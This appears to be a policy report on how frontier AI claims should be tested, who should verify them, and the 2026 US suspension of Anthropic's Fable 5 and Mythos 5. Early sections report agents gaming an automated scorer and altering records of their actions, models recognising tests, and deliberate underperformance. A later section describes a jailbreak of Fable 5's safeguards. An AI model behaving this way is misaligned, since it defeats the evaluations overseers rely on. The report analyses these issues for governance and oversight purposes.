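The test itself may be faulty. ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, estimates that about 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the way the instructions require. A perfect model that followed the rules would therefore score about 60 to 70%, and a higher score would suggest cheating. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

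A saturated benchmark, on which the best models get nearly everything right, can hide a large improvement, as AISI's longest tasks did. A test can also be easier than the real world, as AISI's undefended ranges were. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, report that many existing methods are poorly suited to agents that act on their own over time. A system that answers single questions safely may still go wrong many steps into a long task.

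Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model able both to recognise tests and to deceive could look harmless during an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. Apollo had already raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception in tests might have reflected its awareness of being tested. A model might also deliberately underperform to hide an ability.

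The Hugging Face investigation provides newer evidence that models may try to mislead the people testing them. METR found that hundreds of agents had tried hard to fool the automated scorer, and that many had looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, but about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. Testers often learn about such behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and IAPS warns that competition may push companies towards designs that no longer produce readable reasoning.

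### Can a test show that a system is safe?

Governments increasingly want assurance that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and can't cause a catastrophe. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behaviour can't provide this assurance. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test leaves exactly the same record as a model that never had one. They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when no independent party can reproduce the check or when the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that people draw from it.

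The logic is sound, but the title overstates how much the law demands. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, codes and frameworks but checked the original text of only four. They accepted that a company may be able to comply through documents and self-assessment. They concluded that only one of the seven instruments they examined most closely, California's SB 53, presumes more access than independent verifiers now have. They thought outsiders could at least partly verify what the other six, including the EU's AI Act, require.

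Regulators approve aircraft and medicines based on tests that are never conclusive, and supporters of behavioural testing say that AI is no different. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than how AI fails, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. This difference is real, but a clean test record is still some evidence, because a model with a hidden objective would have to recognise every test and never make a mistake. Varying the tests and monitoring the model in ordinary use make that harder. As models get better at recognising tests, though, a clean record becomes weaker evidence.

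Testers could also examine a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple classifiers that read this activity caught 95 to 99% of a model's deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, the classifiers would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer they caught. The classifiers also need access to the model that outside verifiers rarely get. Secure hardware can already run some checks of this kind without revealing the weights, but only on models much smaller than the largest ones. Seth and Sankarapu say these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

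The proposed rules for a trial of such methods would improve ordinary tests too. An independent body sets the minimum pass mark before the test begins, so the company can't negotiate it down. The two sides agree on a computing budget and report how much of it the tester used. The tester then publishes the outcome, even if it could not reproduce the company's result.

Their argument does not apply to claims that a model can do something. If a model breaks into a network under proper supervision, it has that ability, even if it fails in later attempts. A company's dramatic claim about a new ability is therefore much easier to confirm than its assurance that the same model is safe.

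A safety tester can usually report only that a model withstood certain attacks under certain conditions. If a chatbot refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be almost 0.4%, or about 3,700 failures per million harmful requests, even if the test requests were typical of real ones. A public verifier that found a model "true and safe" would need to say what it had tried and how hard, because readers may otherwise take the finding as a guarantee.

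### What a test report should state

Other people can rely on a test report if it states:

- the original claim, and the narrower version that the testers examined
- the exact checkpoint, its tools and settings, and whether it is the version on sale
- which safeguards were on, what access the testers had and what the company refused
- who wrote the tasks, whether the developer could have seen them, and how they differ from real conditions
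- the number of attempts and successes, with a range for each success rate
- the time and tokens allowed, and whether scores were still rising at the limit
- how the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability
- any sign that the model recognised the test or cheated
- who paid, including for computing, and any ties between the testers and the company or its rivals
- what the testers left out, why, and at whose request

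## Who should do the testing?

AISI could test Mythos only because Anthropic agreed. The terms a tester can get depend on who appoints it, who pays it and what the law lets it demand. Governments tried several combinations of these arrangements in 2026.

### Six kinds of tester

| Tester | Who appoints and pays it | Access by right | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, a technical institute | A UK ministry | None | Results for named models |
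| CAISI, part of a standards body | The US Commerce Department | None | Reports at first, but it has stopped publishing |
| EU AI Office, a regulator | The European Commission, which can also bring in outside experts | Can demand documents and access to models | Findings, minus trade secrets |
| New York's research centre | The state, through a public university | Unclear | Unclear |
| California's private verifiers | The state approves them; the client presumably pays | None | Depends on the contract and the state's rules |
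| Auditors under the White House Accord | Each company hires its own | Whatever the company grants | Depends on the contract |

AISI and CAISI both depend on the companies' consent, and only AISI still publishes its results. An agreement with a company can give a tester access, but it does not protect the tester from its own government.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, to evaluate the model itself. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. In June, according to Stan, Europe also appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, which can alert the office to risks. However, the AI Act mostly covers models on the EU market and exempts research before release, so a claim about an unreleased model, such as December's cryptography claim, may be outside the office's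 reach.

New York announced its New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research on November 10. The centre will check AI companies' work instead of taking their word for it, according to Shanklin (2026) in *New York will independently test AI models*. It will be at Binghamton University, a state university, and will bring together more than 80 researchers, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. The governor's office says the centre will also train AI safety experts, Spangler (2026) reported in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*.

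The centre will use Empire AI, a computing facility that New York's universities share. It could test downloadable models such as DeepSeek's there without anyone's permission. To test closed models, it would need the company's cooperation or a law requiring the company to give access. The centre's main advantage may be that academics expect to publish, and a governor would find them harder to silence than civil servants.

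California chose private testers. On September 9, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent verification organisations (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). These are private bodies that a government licenses or certifies to assess AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to certify them. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods.

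*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that no developer has to use a verifier certified in California. Certification therefore won't give a verifier the right to see a model. From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, requires people who audit AI companies' compliance with state law to register.

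OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. The bill came from Fathom, the group that promotes private verifiers, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The January version described in that analysis would also have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the final law leaves the work to the existing agency. The governor's office called the laws the first of their kind in the nation, although Connecticut had approved a pilot in May with up to five verifiers.

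### The American arrangement

The federal government has not settled on who should test AI models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The framework covers hacking ability, and a classified benchmark determines which models are powerful enough to be included. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by the August deadline and was discussing next steps with the companies. The White House did not publish the framework.

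The test questions need to stay secret, but if outsiders can't examine a benchmark, the public can't tell whether it is too easy, badly marked or already saturated. AISI published the number of steps, the token limits and the success rates for its simulated networks. The White House could do the same without releasing any tasks.

By September 3, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy was among the framework's critics. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

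The second part of the arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #83*). They promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. The White House was considering whether to make these promises legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

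The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on dates for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). By December 31, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Reviews by company boards and standards for controls are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

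Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor, and it favours firms the companies already know. These auditors also wouldn't necessarily test the companies' public claims. The government's own tests are secret and cover only hacking, so an American who wants to know whether a dramatic claim is true may learn nothing from either the audits or the government's tests.

The White House prefers this approach because it thinks the companies know most about AI. "These people are not 12-year-olds," an official said in Curi (2026), *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, adding that companies could slow down their own models if they thought the situation was so dire. Henry Papadatos, who runs the research group SaferAI, replied that the companies' efforts were good but depended on their goodwill.

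### Should the tester also enforce?

American aviation separates crash investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board finds the cause of a crash and makes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules. The board was originally part of the Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s because an investigation may find that the FAA approved a bad design, which the department would have reason to overlook.

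The National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence but can't ground an aircraft. Manufacturers lend it engineers who understand the machine, but those engineers don't help write its conclusions. The FAA must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. People suing for damages can't use the board's final report as evidence, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

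Like the safety board, AISI is separate from any enforcer, but it has no power to compel evidence. A public verifier modelled on the board would have a legal right to access models and records and to publish its findings. A separate regulator would decide how to act on those findings and would have to respond publicly by a set date. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar division for private verifiers, which would provide evidence for regulators, courts and insurers to act on.

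Separating testing from regulation also makes findings easier to believe. A regulator will look foolish if a later test shows that it approved a dangerous model or halted one over an imaginary danger. A tester with no such decisions to defend can report either result. It would still need protection from ministers, as the AD-X2 affair shows.

But aviation is a weaker example than it first appears. Crash investigators often take a year or more, while a government may have only days to decide about a new model. The FAA itself certifies an aircraft's design before it flies, and it delegates much of that work to the manufacturer's employees. This delegation drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both reviews the evidence and decides whether a drug may go on sale. Regulators need staff who understand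 tests well enough to question them, and a company is more likely to cooperate with a body that can keep its product off the market.

So the EU AI Office has good reason to keep its own testers. The lesson from aviation is that someone else should be able to check the Office's work, particularly after an incident or a disputed finding. A tester without enforcement powers is enough for claims that raise no immediate question of stopping a model, such as a claim about expert-level physics.

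### Public or private testers?

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group, argues in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that authority should rest with government, even though it currently lacks the skills. He compares AI companies to players who want to choose the referee. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, wants a technically capable agency, outside audits and legal liability.

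Most American legislation relies on private testers.

| Measure | Status | Who tests | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Up to five approved verifiers | When a company volunteers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Auditors financially independent of the developer | Every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | State-certified verifiers | When a company volunteers |
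| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced September 2025 | A Department of Energy programme | As a condition of deployment |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Verifiers licensed mainly by CAISI | Twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department | Every six months |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the only one of these proposals that would assign testing to a federal agency, the Department of Energy. The department runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. That experience would help in testing claims about weapons or encryption, for which a private tester might lack the necessary clearances.

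The Great American AI Act would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This might persuade more firms to do the work, but it would remove one of the penalties for doing it carelessly. Under Connecticut's scheme, a company that passes can use the result to support its defence in a civil case, so it has even more reason to want a lenient verifier.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) makes the fullest case for private auditors. It argues that governments should not have to supply all the necessary expertise and speed. The auditors it proposes would check a company's claims about safety and security, and examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

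"Frontier AI Auditing" describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which is the best that current practice achieves, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second, which gives auditors more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out the third or fourth. An audit report should therefore state its level, since many readers will assume that an auditor would have caught a company that lied.

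Several members of the group work for organisations that would do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. The group also proposes a non-profit body to oversee the auditors. This body could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Kalkar and colleagues worked out how such a system might run day to day, drawing on institutions in finance, education, public health and science. The survey results they cite come from Alaina Smith, Jasmine McKenzie and Maurice Jones of Virginia State University, who reported to a commission of the Virginia legislature. Virginia has ordered a study of whether verifiers are a good idea.

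Kalkar and colleagues' respondents thought verifiers would be most useful where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was too weak. They rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. For catching real harms, they rated a mixture of verifiers and other kinds of oversight at least as highly as verifiers alone. This is weak evidence about what works, because the respondents were giving opinions about a system that barely exists, and the paper doesn't report how many people answered or who they were.

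The proposed design is more useful than the survey. A verifier would register its plan before testing, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If the company still withheld something important, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so withholding evidence would no longer help the company pass. Each finding would apply only to one version of a model in one use. The same model might need an outside check when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when someone uses it to draft emails.

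Kalkar and colleagues also complain that most American laws and bills concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect ordinary harms. They have a stake in this because they belong to organisations that evaluate AI in everyday use. The complaint is fair when a hospital is choosing a chatbot, but less so when the claim is that a new model can break into banks, because testing should then start with the model itself.

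A public verifier could test claims involving secrets or weapons itself and commission private groups to test the rest, as DARPA commissions outside experts on quantum computing. It would still need enough skilled staff to recognise a bad report.

### Who pays, and who chooses?

An auditor whose client can go elsewhere has reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities. A bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another, so risky mortgage securities received excellent grades. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger in the Accord, under which each company hires its own auditor.

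Under one proposal, companies would pay into a compulsory fund run by an administrator that neither they nor the verifiers control. Verifiers would bid by submitting test plans, and a committee would choose a verifier mainly on competence. The administrator would pay the verifier for each completed stage of work, regardless of the findings. A company could object to a verifier with a conflict of interest but could not pick the replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto.

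There are precedents for making companies fund their own oversight. American public companies must pay fees to support the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews. A voluntary fund is weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms. The trust keeps Meta from paying board members directly, but the board would still run out of money if Meta stopped adding to the trust.

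In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would require AI companies to engage an independent evaluator within six months of its passage. The evaluator would see the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk reports, and could publish its own view. Funding could come from the government or a shared industry fund. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to companies at random, especially when the stakes were high.

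Anthropic has a stake in these rules because they would apply to its largest competitors as well as itself, and a credible outside verdict could help it sell to cautious customers. But its support for random assignment is hard to explain as self-interest, since Anthropic would lose its choice of evaluator. Anthropic also says that a government evaluator could eventually replace the private ones. In September, with no law in place, it chose its own partner, the consulting firm Accenture, and began building an evaluation practice with it.

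Random assignment works only if there are enough good evaluators. If just two groups can test a model's knowledge of biology, a company will soon know what to expect from each. The committee that Kalkar and colleagues propose could match skills to the task more closely, but companies might lobby it. A lottery among groups that the committee considers qualified would combine the advantages of both. A government that grades evaluators could also mark down those whose findings it dislikes, though publishing the reasons for each grade would help prevent this.

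A shortage of experienced testers is probably a bigger obstacle than money. If assessing each of the Accord's six companies took as many tokens as METR's $400,000 investigation of the Hugging Face attack, assessing them all twice a year would cost $4.8 million a year in computing, or $800,000 per company. Salaries would add to this, but any of the six could afford it.

Anthropic's proposal would allow more to be published than the one from Kalkar and colleagues. Its evaluators could publish criticism of a company's risk report or of its behaviour during the review, as long as they protected confidential information. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the company and the oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of the scope, result and limitations. That might be enough for a routine check, but for a dramatic claim, outside experts need enough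 detail to challenge the result, as Epoch AI did with the comparisons between Mythos and GPT-5.5.

### Releases, calendars and claims

Toner suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. Most discussion of testing assumes that it happens just before a release, which she thinks is the wrong moment. Companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly, so any test that stands in the way "could easily turn out to be rushed". A model can also do harm before its release, if it is misused inside the company or stolen.

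A fixed calendar would let testers prepare, remove the temptation to rush them to meet a launch date, and cover unreleased models. But the tests would need to be frequent to keep up with releases. Kalkar and colleagues cite a tracker that puts the average gap between a leading lab's releases at about two months. At that rate, a company releases about six models between Illinois's yearly audits and would release about three between half-yearly ones. A quarterly schedule would miss few of them.

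Tests of dramatic claims need to start when someone makes the claim, rather than on a fixed schedule. If a company makes a claim in April and the next assessment is in June, customers, investors and ministers will have acted by then. Tests prompted by claims would also cover those made by sceptics, which follow no release schedule.

If only a public claim triggered a test, a company with a dangerous model could avoid testing by saying nothing. It could also time its announcements for when the testers were busy. Regular assessments would cover companies that make no claims. They would also speed up the response to a claim, since the tester would already know the company's systems and have results from earlier models for comparison.

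Assessing each leading company every quarter, and setting money aside for urgent tests of public claims, would cover both problems. The reserve that Kalkar and colleagues propose for repeat tests and incidents could fund the urgent tests. A major release could prompt a shorter check of what had changed since the last assessment. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix of periodic, event-driven and continuous checks, and say a finding should lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold. Such a rule might have prevented much of the confusion over the two Mythos checkpoints.

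### Are the testers too close to the companies?

Some White House officials and AI executives distrust the existing evaluators. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Critics also cite evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious danger.

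METR told Axios that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the field say their field has always been small and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to judge their models. These answers reasonably address the charge of a formal conflict. They are less complete on money, because METR accepted free tokens from OpenAI for that investigation, and they don't address friendships, marriages or hopes of a future job.

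An evaluator who is too friendly with a company would probably go easy on it, whereas one committed to the idea that AI is dangerous would probably exaggerate what its models can do. METR's published findings embarrassed OpenAI, which counts against the charge of friendliness. METR also reported that the falsification it found in the agents' records was minor and easy to spot, which someone trying to spread alarm would be unlikely to emphasise. Neither example rules out subtler bias, such as a shared view of which risks deserve attention. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology that such shared views could produce an ideological "monoculture".

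Simple rules can deal with financial conflicts. Evaluators should not assess companies in which they or their close relatives own shares, and should wait before moving between a company and a group that audits it. Firms that test a company should not also sell it advice on fixing what they find. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody has an equally good rule for political or ideological conflicts. Excluding everyone who has ever worried about AI would remove many of the people who know how to test it, and their replacements would also have opinions about AI.

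A better remedy is to include people who disagree. Daniel Stenberg had doubts about Mythos but still gave its report on curl a fair reading. A verifier could pair a worried evaluator with a sceptical one and have them agree on the test and the pass mark before either sees a result. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models. Rivals would look hard for faults, but they would also have reason to invent them, and few companies would give a competitor that much access to their models.

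A verifier can also test the evaluators. Forensic laboratories sometimes slip samples with known answers into routine work to see whether their analysts get them right. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the same for AI evaluators. A verifier could give them one model in which the developer had hidden an ability and another that the developer had trained to lack it. Evaluators who were too trusting would tend to miss the ability in the first model, and overly suspicious ones might report it in the second.

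## When may a government halt a deployment, and on what evidence?

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had explicit legal power to take a general-purpose AI model off the market. No American law gives an official that power. When the US government wanted to stop two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls, which Congress had designed for goods and technology leaving the country.

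### What existing law allows

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models for compliance and for systemic risk, meaning a danger on the scale of the whole EU. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

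The EU AI Act sets a clearer standard of evidence for requesting new safeguards than for requesting a recall, even though a recall is the more severe step. The Commission can request new safeguards against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a recall wherever that is "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires such measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect stronger evidence for a recall, but legislators did not specify how much stronger. The Commission can also settle a case by making the developer's own promises binding.

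California, New York and Illinois have the main American laws on frontier models, and none of them lets officials stop a release because a model is dangerous. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines for violations. New York's legislature at first passed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but the final law left it out.

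Regulators of older products can act faster. The FAA can ground an entire type of aircraft before anyone knows why one crashed. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, the agency at first saw no basis for a grounding. China and the EU grounded the aircraft, and the FAA followed three days after the crash, once new data suggested that the two accidents had a common cause. US airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months. Recalls of consumer goods usually start more slowly. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission normally has to hold a hearing before it can order a recall, so it negotiates most recalls with manufacturers.

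An AI company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, and can repair it without visiting customers. A halt can therefore be quicker to impose and lift than grounding aircraft or recalling a product. But no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are small AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement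 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon's researchers then found a way past them. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

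Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12, and at 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

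The order lasted 18 days. On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic House members sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with both their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

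Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic committed to giving the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a voluntary industry standard.

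CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had reached an agreement with the Commerce Department. Anthropic described its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear which ones the government demanded. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

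The administration and Anthropic agreed that Amazon had got past a safeguard but disagreed about almost everything else. The administration's account comes mainly from officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and from David Sacks, the former White House adviser, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic's account comes from its own statements and from people close to the company.

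| Point in dispute | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak unlocked | The full hacking ability of Mythos 5, or in Sacks's words the "operability of a cyber weapon" | A few simple, already known flaws that other public models also find |
| How the company responded | It brushed off the warning and refused to repair the model or withdraw it | It never refused; officials gave no details and wanted Fable 5 withdrawn within 90 minutes |
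| Whether Amodei was available | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| Whether a halt was justified | Yes, as a last resort against a reckless company | No; the same standard would stop every new frontier model |

Officials had some reason for alarm. Anthropic had been warning publicly for two months about what Mythos could do, and Fable's safeguards were the main barrier between those abilities and the public. The administration had also told the company that this launch would be the first test of Trump's new executive order on AI. Senator Mark Warner also said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos had compromised "almost all" of a classified environment within hours. saanyaojha's *The AI Kill Switch*, which relays the claim from The Economist, cautions that nobody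 has said whether this was a live network, what access the model started with or how much humans helped it. It was probably a controlled test.

Anthropic's strongest evidence came later, when it gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. A security researcher who had seen the findings said Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI", according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, although the government had treated the safeguards as broken.

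These tests are evidence against the claim that Amazon had unlocked a cyber weapon, but Anthropic ran them itself, and CAISI has published nothing about its own tests. Anthropic's tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had asked for. A technique that exposes minor flaws in one attempt might expose serious ones if someone kept trying, and nobody could have ruled this out on the afternoon of June 12.

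The inclusion of Mythos 5 is harder to explain. A way past Fable's safeguards was little evidence about a model that had fewer safeguards and that only trusted partners could use. Taking it away from those partners also deprived allied countries of a tool for defending their networks, as Axios pointed out.

Much of the case is still secret. The government's letter, in which Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. Anthropic says officials described the jailbreak to it only verbally. Amazon would not discuss its advice to the government. Rasser, who works at a think tank on technology and national security, notes that outsiders still don't know the technical details or whether any third party checked Amazon's claim before the government acted on it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely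 arbitrary" because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. That may be too harsh, since officials could have had private evidence, but they gave the public no way to check whether they did.

### An export licence to use a chatbot

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, uses these private letters to tell an individual company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. They take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. BIS has used them fairly regularly to stop companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

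Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for his use of them.

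The department had never treated an AI model as a controlled item. The Biden administration wrote a rule controlling models' weights, but the Trump administration dropped it. Export law fits weights better than a running model, because weights are the technology itself and someone could carry them abroad. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so controlling them would hardly have affected customers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out that this would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

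To apply export controls to a model's customers, the government had to treat using the model as exporting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But BIS stated in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough.

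The government's best reply is that using a model can transfer some of its technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

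Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. But he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and Lutnick had restricted the two models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answers.

The order was also far broader than the concern Lutnick cited. The rule on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, but the order applied to all foreigners. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, was affected and sued the government on June 23. Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority, and told the court that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on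 AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No court has therefore ruled on whether Lutnick's order was lawful, and the government could issue a similar one.

### GPT-5.6, a halt without an order

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the government intervened in a second launch. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

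OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". By July 8 the administration had cleared a general release. The delay was shorter than the suspension of Fable 5, and no customer lost access to a model they already relied on.

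The government issued no halt order and needed no legal authority, because OpenAI complied voluntarily. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best models, and could not be sure it was safe to refuse. The executive order of June 2 had expressly ruled out creating a licensing system for AI, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the two interventions, together with the government's secret testing framework, amount to one.

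A request also leaves less to review than an order does. Legion had an order it could challenge in court, but a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 had nothing to challenge, and the government published no finding that the model was dangerous.

### A closed list of violations

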